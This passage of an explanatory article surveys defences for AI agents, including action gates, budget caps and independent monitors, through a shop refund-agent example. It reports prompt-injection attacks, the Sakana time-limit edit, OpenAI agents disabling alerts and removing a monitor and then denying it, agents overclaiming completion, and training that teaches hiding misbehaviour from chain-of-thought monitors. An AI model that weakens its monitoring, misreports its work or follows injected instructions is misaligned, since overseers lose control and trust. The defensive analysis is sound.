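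The six rules in the prompt had much less effect. They cut the share of final answers with a protected value from 27.5% without them to 3.7%, but the share of runs in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. The agents still received protected data but disclosed it less often. A reviewer model that read the agent's messages also came too late, because the agent had already received the data, and 58.6% of its runs failed.

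Much of the protection came from filtering the results. With one model, a version of the gate that could only refuse calls, narrow queries and drop whole records kept 46.7% of runs free of failures. Adding the removal of fields raised this to 69.4%, adding the masking of whole fields and the blocking of changes to forbidden fields raised it to 88.6%, and adding the masking of patterns inside text raised it to 100%. A gate that could only allow or refuse calls would have let through many permitted records that contained secrets.

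The gate also greatly reduced failures caused by an attacker model that rephrased its requests after each reply. On 20 tasks, this attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the gate and in 2 of 227 with it. But the attacker didn't have the gate's rules and didn't probe the connectors for flaws.

The share of runs in which the agent did the requested job, as graded by a model, fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. This overstates how much the gate reduces completion of ordinary work, because the authors chose tasks in which the gate should usually intervene. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the gate should refuse or hold the request, and no agent behind the gate completed any of these. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged. Agents completed those in 90.0% of runs, but five tasks are too few to show how often the gate blocks legitimate requests. The share of runs that did the permitted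 work without a leak or a forbidden change rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The gate needs no extra model calls, but the authors didn't measure the delay that the proxy adds.

Some information leaked even though the gate worked as intended. In four of 1,065 runs, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another run, the agent filtered records by parts of a hidden email address and found one match for "yara" and one for "singh". It could do this because the gate withheld the field but still let the database search it. The shop would have the same leak if its agent could count the refunds for customers whose hidden notes contain "fraud".

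### What three other designs change

Kairos instead puts the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and checks the file changes and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. A refund request crosses that boundary whether it comes from a Python script or the refund tool. The drawback is that the gate receives a web address and some values, with no connector to identify them as a refund.

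Kairos checks whether the operator has forbidden the action, whether the values that steer it (such as the recipient) came from a trusted source, and whether the data may go to that destination. It blocks a forbidden action at once. If the action passes the other two checks as well, it goes ahead. Otherwise, Kairos holds it for a language model or a person to decide on later. Meanwhile, the agent continues with a private copy of the changed file or a stand-in for the reply.

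Waiting can produce evidence for the decision. In one example, a coding agent follows a web guide's instructions to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so the installation looks normal. Kairos holds it, and when the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, the judge has good reason to discard the hook. The delay is less useful for a payment, because if the agent needs the real answer to a request, the request has to wait for a decision anyway.

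*Agenra* changes how much one can prove about the gate. Each action needs a permission from the user's list and one from the application's list, and the proved core counts how often each permission has been used. Such permissions are easy to get wrong. Suppose the shop's gate has one permission to refund order B, followed by one to refund order A, and uses the first that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either order. A refund on A now uses up that permission, so a legitimate refund on B is blocked, while the other permission allows a second refund on A. On 51 policy changes written for the paper, *Agenra*'s checks approved all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Approval doesn't mean that a change is safe. For example, raising a limit from one message to two breaks no workflow, but it allows a second message.

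*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a gate for coding agents that intercepts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. A preset profile of 60 rules permits common harmless requests. A language model judges the rest by whether they are safe and whether the task needs them, and the gate reuses these decisions within the run. An average task led to 28,167 decisions, of which the model made only 7.8.

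Checking system calls exposes attacks that a tool call hides. In one test, a tool described as a checker for code patches also tried to delete a system password file. The tool call looked harmless, but the system call showed which file would be deleted, and the gate blocked the deletion while letting the rest of the tool run. A rival monitor that reviews events after they happen also detected the attack, but only after the file had been deleted.

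| Gate | Attacks or leaks, without and with the gate | Work completed, without and with the gate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone and colleagues | 57.6% and 0.2% | 79.1% and 60.9% | not measured |
| *Kairos* | 47.0% and 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% | about 2 ms per file operation and 1 ms per request, plus the judge's time |
| *Agenra* | 15 of 20 and 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 and 5 of 20 | 1 to 3 ms for a workflow of three to five calls, tools included |
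| Joos and Pradel | 99.4% and 10.6% | 71.5% and 72.9% | 47 seconds on a 60-second task |

The rows aren't comparable because the agents, attacks and tasks differ. Each row's results come from the gate's own authors. The completion figures for Kairos and AgentBouncer come from runs without an attack, and the others from runs that include attacks. The Kairos benchmarks used simulated tools, so they covered its rules and its judge but not the virtual machine. On more open-ended tasks under attack, Kairos also lowered completion from 55.5% to 37.1%, mostly because later steps depended on actions it was holding.

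The Agenra row shows results for the model on which the most attacks succeeded, and a simple guard that the authors wrote by hand also stopped all 15. With three configurations of newer Claude models, no attack in the GitHub trials succeeded even without a guard, so those trials show no security benefit from either guard. The main reason to value Agenra's proofs is therefore that they rule out errors in the gate's own code, since the agent trials add little support.

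### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same request, an engineer can test them, and no wording in a ticket can override them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, is the best answer to the usual objection that fixed rules can't take context into account. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does, and keeps the changes only if the rules permit them. It also labels files, and the labels follow the data when it moves. For example, Tether lets an agent upload a status report to an outside site, but refuses the identical command after the agent copies a confidential inventory over the report, because the file now carries the label "sensitive".

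Tether used one set of rules for all tasks, plus labels for each task's sensitive files. It blocked every attack within its scope on two coding benchmarks and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through databases and background programs, whose activity Tether can't follow in detail, and attacks that break no rule about where data may go.

The best evidence for using a model comes from tests that removed it. Without the judge and the holding of actions, Kairos stopped attacks about as well, but agents completed only 42.7% of tasks instead of 85.1%. Without its model, AgentBouncer stopped all 340 attacks, but the share of solved tasks fell from 72.9% to 8.2%. Joos and Pradel give an example of why rules need to take the user's request into account. Adding a line to a user's shell settings is necessary if the user asked for a new program path, but suspicious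 if the user asked for a correction to a help file. A rule that covers both tasks has to allow the change in both or refuse it in both.

However, these comparisons put the rules at a disadvantage. AgentBouncer's 60 rules didn't permit the agent to write to the code it was supposed to repair, because the model was meant to decide such cases. The 8.2% is therefore a result for an incomplete rule set and provides little evidence about how a complete one would perform. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern.

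Two systems from 2025 tried to get task-specific rules without a person writing them. In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any untrusted text, and rules control where each value may go. In Progent, a model derives the permitted tool calls from the task, and the gate enforces them. *Kairos* tested both on the same benchmark. CaMeL let through 0.2% of attacks but completed only 38.0% of the harmless tasks, while Progent let through 11.5% and completed 78.2%. Neither suits work whose steps only become clear along the way. On a benchmark of such tasks, Progent completed 6.7%, and CaMeL couldn't be tested because it fixes its program at the start.

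A model that judges actions also reads text that an attacker may have written. AgentBouncer let through 14.1% of attacks that planted instructions in the task description and 7.1% of other attacks. When an attacker rewrote its injections against Kairos over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded. These were mainly cases where the user had told the agent to follow a document and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's.

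The judge and the agent may also be the same model, as they were in the main tests of both systems. AgentBouncer did better in this setup than Yang's results would predict, since those suggest that the two would share many errors. As the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna set off the attack in 98.5% of runs, and as the judge it prevented the harm in about nine out of ten. This is probably because the judge saw different evidence. The agent had read the description of a useful tool, while the judge received a request to delete a password file. A judge that reads the same ticket as the refund agent would not have this advantage.

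Much of the disagreement is about what the model may overrule. In Kairos, the model can allow an action that the rules left undecided but can't reverse a refusal. NVIDIA recommends a stricter arrangement, in which risk signals such as anomaly scores may reduce an agent's authority but never add to it. This suits the refund agent, because the shop can describe its narrow job in advance. Fixed rules decide what is allowed, and a model may only refuse a refund or send it to the employee. A coding agent has to work on any project, and the measured loss of useful work makes it hard to do without a model that can also approve actions.

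### What no gate can do

A gate can enforce only the rules it has been given. *Agenra* describes a test in which an agent had to send Alice a single message containing a public summary of a private report. The rules required public text, Alice's address from a particular directory and a single message, but they didn't require the text to be the summary. In a later replay of calls from the trials, the proved core admitted five messages containing other public text, while the hand-written guard rejected all five. The missing rule was then added, but it checks only which tool produced the text. An attacker's text that has passed through the summary tool still gets through unless a further rule restricts where the tool's input came from.

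The owner policy has the same weakness. If the finance manager forgets to include the rule that sale items are non-refundable, the gate will follow the policy and allow those refunds every time. Software can find rules that contradict each other or never apply, but as Millstone and colleagues point out, it can't check whether a valid rule is the one the organisation wanted.

A gate also cannot detect a false value from a source it trusts. If the order database lists the $60 teapot at $600, the gate allows a $75 refund because the order is genuine and the amount is below both the recorded price and the agent's $80 limit. Every step from identity to credential works as it should. Even when the record is correct, a $60 refund goes through if the customer lied about the teapot being broken.

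## Why should an agent not control its own budget?

A budget limits the shop's daily total by keeping a running count and blocking anything that would take the count past a cap. This works only if the agent can't change the count, the cap or the program that compares them.

The shop needs two budgets of this kind, one for the refunds the agent pays out and one for the tokens the model uses. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the external and the internal budget. The internal one is harder to enforce, because nobody knows exactly how many tokens a model call will use until it has finished.

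### Knowing, estimating and changing a budget

It may help an agent use its budget well if the prompt states the cap and the amount left, and if the agent can estimate accurately how much the rest of the task will need. But the limit holds only if the agent can't change it, which means none of its tool calls can raise the cap, lower the recorded usage or turn off the check.

A limit that exists only in the prompt depends on the agent to comply. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) told a coding agent that its task had a total budget of 1,532 tokens, but didn't enforce it. The agent used 9,281 tokens per run on average, about six times the stated budget, compared with 10,088 when it wasn't told the budget.

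A spending limit stored in a file doesn't reliably constrain the agent if its Python tool can write to that file, as with the refund gate's settings earlier. A counter is also unreliable if the agent updates it itself, for instance by calling a "record spending" tool after each purchase. One missed call makes the count too low, even if the agent isn't cheating.

### The Sakana time limit

The best-known case of an agent changing its own limit involves the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024. Its language model proposes machine-learning experiments, edits the code, runs it and writes a paper about the results. Sakana's paper, as quoted in the 2024 blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, reported that when experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The post presented this as a harmless early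 example of an AI system removing a restriction on its resources.

A commenter on the post, nostalgebraist, compared the story with the code Sakana had released and proposed a less dramatic explanation. The system's job was to edit a script called experiment.py, and the timing code in Sakana's screenshot looks like code from that script. The released version enforces its time limit in a separate harness file, which the system doesn't edit. The released prompts contained no instruction to leave the time limit alone. The screenshot seems to come from an earlier, unreleased version, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

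If it is right, the agent changed a line in a file it had been asked to change, and the case is weak evidence that AI systems seek resources. It still shows that the limit was in the wrong place, because the edit would have lengthened the run whatever the reason for it. The released version puts the limit outside the script, but Sakana described its sandboxing as minimal, so the experiment code may still have been able to reach the harness.

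### How budgets overrun in practice

Most overruns have more ordinary causes. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint, catalogues 63 cases in which users of agent software reported spending more than they intended. Khan chose 21 open-source projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and either offered a budget setting or had a complaint about runaway costs. Khan then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. The other 47 were 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget feature, 14 requests for such a feature and 5 borderline cases.

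The largest loss reported by a user was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days. In one project, a component that observed the agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single model call.

Khan sorts the reports into eight causes. The shares below are of all 110 reports, because the paper doesn't break down the 63 overruns separately.

| Cause | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or its software retries in a loop | 27 | 25% |
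| The developer can't see the cost, or sees a wrong figure | 22 | 20% |
| The prompt keeps growing | 13 | 12% |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 | 12% |
| The software has no budget feature | 12 | 11% |
| Several sub-agents spend at once | 11 | 10% |
| The software silently drops a setting meant for the provider | 6 | 5% |
| Images or other media inflate the prompt | 6 | 5% |

These shares are rough, because a second person who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's κ of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The two agreed much more, at 0.84, on whether a report described a bug or requested a feature. The catalogue also doesn't show how common overruns are, since Khan selected projects partly because they had such complaints. Khan found similar reports in 12 of a second set of 20 projects, chosen only by popularity,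 but one person did all the reading and often saw only the title and first comment.

These bugs had varied causes, which is a good argument for a cap that doesn't depend on any of them. Maintainers fixed several of the bugs within a day or two of a report, but at least one user had paid by then. A cap would have limited the loss from a retry loop or an oversized image before anyone understood the bug.

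### Reserve, refuse, settle

A budget control can prevent overspending by reserving the most that a call could cost before the call is sent. Comparing the running total with the cap isn't enough. If the agent has spent $9.95 of $10 and the next call costs 20 cents, a check before the call would allow it, and a check afterwards would come too late, with $10.15 already spent. Schedulers for shared computers have reserved resources in this way for decades, as Khan notes, but the amount a job will take is usually known in advance.

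Let B be the cap, S the spending settled so far and R the sum of all outstanding reservations. For each call, the program that enforces the budget does the following:

1. It computes the worst-case cost w, which is (upper bound on input tokens × input price) + (output limit × output price).
2. In one indivisible step, it refuses the call if S + R + w > B, and otherwise adds w to R.
3. It sends the call with that output limit.
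4. When the reply arrives, it subtracts w from R and adds the actual cost a to S.
5. If it never gets a reliable figure for the cost, it subtracts w from R and adds w to S.

Step 2 ensures that S + R never exceeds B. Step 4 replaces w with a, which can't increase the sum as long as a ≤ w. Total spending therefore stays within the cap.

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. A call with 20,000 input tokens and an output limit of 2,000 reserves $0.06 + $0.03 = $0.09. If the model produces only 500 tokens, the actual cost is $0.0675, and the remaining $0.0225 becomes available again.

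The same steps work for the refund budget, where the reservation can be exact because the tool call states the amount. If the payment provider doesn't answer, step 5 counts the reserved money as spent, because the refund may still go through after the harness has stopped waiting.

For model calls, the procedure works only if w really is the worst case. Khan lists several ways it might not be. Some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, so Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning limits as the main control for these models. A provider may also raise its prices or add text to the prompt after the client has sent it. If the client cancels a reply midway, the final usage figure may never arrive, and a program that records only reported usage will undercount. Step 5 guards against only this last error.

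A cautious estimate also reserves more money than a call needs. Khan's default method estimates the number of tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved 2.5 times the actual cost at the median and 6.2 times on average. Near the cap, it therefore rejects calls that the remaining budget could have covered. Having the provider count the tokens first reduces the ratio of reserved to actual cost to about 1.0 to 1.1, but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

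Each retry needs its own reservation, because the provider may bill for every attempt. A retry loop then ends no later than when the budget runs out. The counter has to sit below the code that retries. If it sits above a client library that silently repeats a failed request three times, one reservation covers four attempts.

### Eight sub-agents and fifty cents

Step 2 has to be indivisible because several calls may arrive at once. Suppose the shop's agent has a $10 cap and has spent $9.50 when it starts eight sub-agents to handle the queue. All eight check the total at once, find $0.50 left, and each make a call that costs $0.40. Every check is correct when it happens, but the total reaches $9.50 + 8 × $0.40 = $12.70.

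With one shared reservation counter, the first sub-agent to request funds reserves $0.40 and brings the total to $9.90. The next request would bring it to $10.30, so the counter rejects that call and the six after it, and spending stops at $9.90.

Khan reproduced this error with three concurrent sub-agents, a cap of $0.0006 and calls that cost $0.00023 each. Without a lock on the counter, all three calls went ahead and broke the cap in all 30 trials. Locking the counter and reserving the estimated cost of each call kept spending within the cap in all 30 trials. The model's settings made its replies almost identical from trial to trial, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real systems fail this way. The locked counter let only one sub-agent run, although the cap had room for two, because Khan reserved $0.00031 per call and two reservations would have exceeded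 the cap.

Khan proposes a library for the programming language Rust that makes this mistake hard to write. A budget is a value that the program can use only once. Spending from it or dividing it uses up the old value and produces new ones, so two sub-agents can't hold the same 50 cents. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it on.

The library protects the operator from programming errors, a narrower benefit than the paper's title might suggest. A correctly locked counter in a language other than Rust enforces the cap equally well, and for a single agent, four lines of Python did as well as the library. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust. The library also doesn't restrain code outside the program, so an agent that can run its own script with the provider's key can spend money that isn't counted against the budget.

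An operator could instead divide the remaining money among the sub-agents. In the shop's case, each would get 6.25 cents and none could afford its 40-cent call. Khan's test had the same problem: dividing the cap by three left each sub-agent with less than the estimated cost of one call. A shared counter wastes less, but one sub-agent can use most of the money. When Khan let four sub-agents share $0.05, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. A shared cap with a lower limit for each sub-agent avoids both problems.

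Sub-agents with separate keys can exceed a shared cap without any bug. If each of the eight sub-agents has its own key from the model provider with a $10 limit, together they can spend $80. The shop then needs a limit on the account above the keys, or one program that holds all the keys and keeps one count. A lock inside one program also doesn't cover copies of that program on other servers, so Khan recommends a central service that hands out reservations to them.

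### Limits in the client, in a gateway and at the provider

An operator can enforce a budget in the client (the harness or a library inside it), in a gateway that all model calls pass through, or at the model provider. The comparison below mostly follows Khan and includes the ways each limit can be bypassed because of where it is enforced.

| Place | What it can stop | How finely | What gets past it |
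|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A call before it leaves the harness | Per task, agent, sub-agent or call | Code that calls the provider without using the counter |
| Gateway | Any call sent through it, from any program | Per key or user, across several providers | Direct calls with a provider's key |
| Provider | Any call billed to the account, including one from a forgotten script | Usually per account or workspace | Spending with another provider, and one sub-agent using up the others' share |

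The provider's limit is the hardest to bypass, because no code on the shop's machines helps enforce it. It also uses better data, since the provider counts what it will bill, while a client depends on the usage figure the provider sends back. But it is coarse, so a monthly limit of $2,000 on the account won't stop the refund agent from spending $1,900 on one ticket. Khan therefore recommends a provider limit as the outer layer and a finer limit inside it.

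The client's limit is the most fine-grained, but it is independent of the agent only if the agent can't reach the program that keeps the count. If the harness runs under the same account as the agent's Python tool, a script run by the agent can edit the counter. A gateway on another machine avoids this if only the gateway holds the provider's key.

When a limit is checked also matters. Khan ran one retry loop under five existing arrangements with a cap of $0.02, and all five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps, which is a poor guide to cost. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, such limits let spending reach nearly 14 times the cap. The other two, a callback in the client and a gateway, counted dollars but checked only after each reply, so they let one call too many through. That is a serious overrun on a two-cent cap, but on a $10 cap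 it would cost a few cents for each call in progress, which many operators could accept.

### When someone inflates the bill

Overruns can also be deliberate. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker makes the victim pay for useless computation. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks by a malicious tool that the agent is already allowed to use. The tool returns a long but plausible answer and suggests another call. The harness keeps the answer in the conversation, so the provider bills for it again with every later model call.

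If the initial prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N model calls process

total input = N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

With P = 1,000, T = 2,000 and N = 20, this comes to 400,000 tokens. The tool sent only 38,000 tokens, but the agent paid for most of them many times. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill.

In tests on six model families, one session processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. The dollar figures are more informative, because the sessions started from triggers of 2 to 10 tokens, which makes such ratios large. The most expensive of 69 attack sessions cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine harmless ones.

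Zhang and colleagues propose limits on the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The harness checks all four before it sends a tool result back to the model. The limits stopped all 123 replays of 41 recorded attacks, each run under strict, medium and relaxed settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the team also constructed seven traces that stay below particular thresholds. The medium setting stopped these too, at a cost of up to $0.105, slightly above its $0.10 cap. It can exceed the cap because the harness doesn't reserve the cost of a call in advance and only stops the next call after the cap is passed.

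Stopping attacks was easier than avoiding interruptions to legitimate workflows. The medium limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. A revised rule applies that limit only when the prompt is growing suspiciously. It interrupted none of these workflows and, together with the other limits, still stopped all 41 attacks.

A fixed cost cap had the same problem with long tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a budget that starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the harness verifies that the agent has reached milestones. Claims by the model or its tools that the work is going well don't release any money. With this rule the agent completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10. But the rule also allowed up to 60% more spending, and they didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16, so the result shows that more money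 helped but not how much worse a simple higher cap would have been.

The principle is still sound because the agent does not control the evidence used to justify a larger budget. For example, the shop could release more tokens each time the payment provider confirms a refund, rather than each time the agent marks a ticket as solved.

Few projects seem to have such limits. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for MCP tool servers and connection software. They found signs of at least one of the four limits in 71 repositories, and signs of all four in none. But these repositories mostly contain the tool's side of the connection, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the limits belong on the agent's side, so the scan doesn't show how many harnesses have them.

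### Can an agent tell what it will need?

An operator might let an agent request its own budget to avoid interrupted tasks. Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can predict how much they will need. They recorded runs by five models in four settings: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering web-style research questions, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run step by step and had the model either give a range for how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible.

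In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the estimated ranges were too low more often than too high. Task success correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates (about 0.35). Models also recognised failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Agents with this bias would tend to request too little at first and then request more to continue with hopeless tasks. Their estimates are still useful for stopping early. Ending each recorded run as soon as the model labelled it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The harness can therefore safely use an agent's estimate to shorten a run, though fewer tasks will be finished, but it shouldn't use the estimate to extend one.

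### Does it help to tell the agent its budget?

Once a program outside the agent enforces the cap, the only question about telling the agent is whether it helps. Nabi and colleagues tested this on 136 small program repairs, each run four times per condition. Their harness blocks a call if the tokens used so far, the next prompt and a reserve for the reply would together exceed the cap. Because any added sentence might change a model's behaviour, one condition used a placebo, a neutral sentence of roughly the same length as the budget announcement.

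| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced | Repairs solved | Tokens per solved repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Neutral | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing a cap that allowed about two attempts cut the tokens per solved repair about twelvefold, but lowered the share of repairs solved by 20 percentage points. The share solved depended heavily on the cap. In a smaller set of tasks, the agent solved 63.0% with a cap of about one attempt and 82.4% with a cap of four.

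The budget announcement didn't help. It seemed to raise the share of solved repairs by 4.4 percentage points over adding no sentence, but the neutral sentence raised it by 7.2 points. Compared with the neutral sentence, the announcement lowered the share by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7). A running countdown of the remaining tokens made no clear difference. Without the neutral sentence as a placebo, it would have been easy to conclude that agents work better when they know their budget.

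The result comes from small open models on short tasks. These agents had little use for the information because each turn they submitted a complete program and learned how many tests it passed, which left hardly anything to plan. The refund agent, by contrast, can decide which tickets to read first and how many records to look up. If the shop wants to show it the remaining budget, it should compare that message with a neutral one of the same length and keep the cap where it is in both cases.

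## Why should an agent not control its own monitor?

A budget control compares two numbers, but a monitor has to judge whether a series of actions makes sense. That takes more information and often a language model, so the agent has more ways to influence the monitor. The agent may be able to change the monitor's settings or stop it, and it may write the records that the monitor reads. If the two run on the same model or similar ones, the monitor may accept the agent's mistakes even when the agent has no access to it.

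### Three kinds of influence and a remedy for each

Suppose the shop's monitor is a program that reads the log every minute and emails the finance manager when one customer gets more than three refunds in a week. It runs on the same server as the agent's Python tool, under the same account. A script the agent runs to clean up old processes could stop the monitor, and one that tidies the settings could delete the manager's address, so the monitor would keep running but nobody would receive its alarms.

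The remedy is to run the monitor as a separate process on another machine, with credentials the agent doesn't have, and to keep its settings there too. The system also has to detect when the monitor stops running. The monitor could send the refund gate a signal every minute, and the gate could block refunds when the signals stop.

Agents have weakened their own monitoring in practice. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed two such cases during internal coding tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), one agent suppressed the monitor's alerts, while the other removed the monitor from software it was migrating, then denied it. Neither agent was under attack. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation, so the cases don't establish that the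 agents were trying to escape oversight, but both agents weakened the monitoring regardless of intent. OpenAI has since instructed the model that reviews its agents' actions to block such changes, and it plans to terminate any workload whose monitoring falls short. Termination is the stronger remedy because it doesn't rely on a reviewer recognising every harmful change.

An agent that cannot alter its monitor can still mislead it if the monitor reads a log that the agent fills in through a "record action" tool. If the agent enters a $600 refund as $60, the monitor sees nothing unusual. The tools should write the records instead, so that the agent can change them only by changing what it does. The payment provider's list of transactions shows what it paid out, the mail server's log shows what it sent, and the operating system can record which files the Python code opened.

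A monitor with its own machine and accurate records can still fail if it judges actions the same way as the agent, like the judge that accepts the same forged note. It helps to use a different mechanism, such as a rule that flags every refund on a sale item. The rule will still raise an alarm if someone writes in a ticket that sale items are now refundable. Where the shop needs a model's judgement, it can use a different model from the agent's, but it should also give that model different evidence, because judges from different vendors still missed many of the same actions in Yang's test.

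### Models that judge models like themselves

Ghanem's warning that a judge favours similar models comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues. One of their judges, Gemma-2-27B, assessed about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. The models ranged from a SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, and five belonged to the judge's own Gemma 2 family.

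This bias is especially bad in a monitor because it makes the monitor most lenient towards an agent like itself. However, the study covered only answers, not actions such as issuing refunds or running commands, so we can't tell from it how many harmful actions such a monitor would miss.

An agent that reports on its own work is the extreme case. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how far operators can trust such reports. They gave agents built on seven models the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to produce files and are graded by tests they can't see. Each agent's claimed completion rate was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than its pass rate. The best agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 62 tasks but claimed to have completed all 87, so its reports couldn't help an operator decide which tasks to check.

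Li and colleagues also extracted 509 instructions from the material the agents could see. The agents carried out between 79.6% and 86.4% of them, so in many cases they claimed to have completed a task after skipping an instruction they could see.

### Letting a specification sign off

SpecHarness, the system that Li and colleagues propose, takes the decision that work is complete away from the agent:

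1. Before the run, a language model turns the task, its guidelines and the visible files into a list of requirements, each linked to the passage it came from.
2. A requirement becomes mandatory only if software outside the agent can collect evidence for it and a tested check can judge that evidence. Vague or subjective requirements remain advice.
3. The agent plans, acts and repairs its mistakes. It can propose that the task is finished, but it can't mark any requirement as met.
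4. SpecHarness collects the evidence, runs the check and records a pass or a failure in a ledger that the agent can't edit.
5. If something that a check depended on changes later, the ledger marks that result as out of date.
6. The task counts as finished only when every mandatory requirement has a current pass.

The shop could keep a ticket open until the payment provider's record shows exactly one refund, on the right order and for the right amount. If an employee later corrects the order, the check has to run again.

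Across the seven models, the average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share of runs that ended in an accepted but wrong result fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted wrong results fell from 25 to 6. Li and colleagues tested the fifth step separately by making 248 changes that invalidated earlier checks. The system would have relied on the outdated result every time without that step, but never did so with it.

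These gains come from the whole system, which also tells the agent what failed and lets it try again, so they don't isolate the benefit of removing the agent's power to sign off. The team ran an ablation, removing one part at a time, to help separate these effects, but its most important figure can't be right. The version without the ledger's commit step is listed as passing 81.6% of tasks and wrongly accepting another 25.3%, which adds up to more than 100%.

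The list of requirements is also less independent than the ledger, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the list and was one of the agents. If the model misreads an instruction in the same way in both roles, the agent does the wrong thing and the check approves it. For a fixed job like refunds, a person could read the list once before the agent starts.

### What the auto-mode classifier sees

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user to approve each risky action. In auto mode, a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's other text, the agent's descriptions of its tool calls, or the results that the tools return.

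Anthropic leaves the agent's text out of the classifier's input because the agent could argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It leaves out tool results because attackers' instructions usually arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier doesn't receive the file. It does receive the agent's attempt to send passwords to an address that the user didn't mention, and that is enough for it to refuse the action.

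Anthropic compared this selection with two others. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in the input.

Delegation can undermine this selection. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so the agent writes the part of the evidence that the classifier relies on most. Everything the sub-agent does then looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the agent delegates, while the user's original request is still visible.

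The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls sampled from Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far, though with so few cases, sampling error alone would allow a true miss rate between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

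The classifier's two stages use the same model and the same evidence, so they are not independent layers, though an operator might mistake them for that. The first stage gives a quick verdict. If the verdict is "block", the second stage reasons at length and either upholds or overturns it. Because the second stage can remove blocks but not add them, it cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on the 52 actions from 6.6% to 17%.

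The classifier described in that account runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model checks another. Keeping the agent's arguments from the classifier doesn't prevent both models from making the same mistake about what a user meant, and Anthropic's figures don't show how often this happens.

### Training against the monitor's evidence

Many models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool, and OpenAI's monitors read this text. The shop would learn more from a line such as "the customer probably made this up, but a refund closes the ticket" than from any transaction record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. The chain of thought helps only if the model doesn't learn to leave out the revealing parts.

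Training could teach an agent to hide misbehaviour from its monitor. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, graders score them, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Suppose the refund agent skips the damage check on 20 of every 100 tickets and always writes that it is skipping it. If the developer lowers the score whenever a monitor finds such a line, training rewards the agent both for doing the check and for skipping it without saying so. Say the agent ends up skipping 15 checks and mentioning only 5 of them. Alarms have fallen by 75%, but skipped checks have fallen by only 25%, and the monitor now misses two-thirds of them when it used to miss none.

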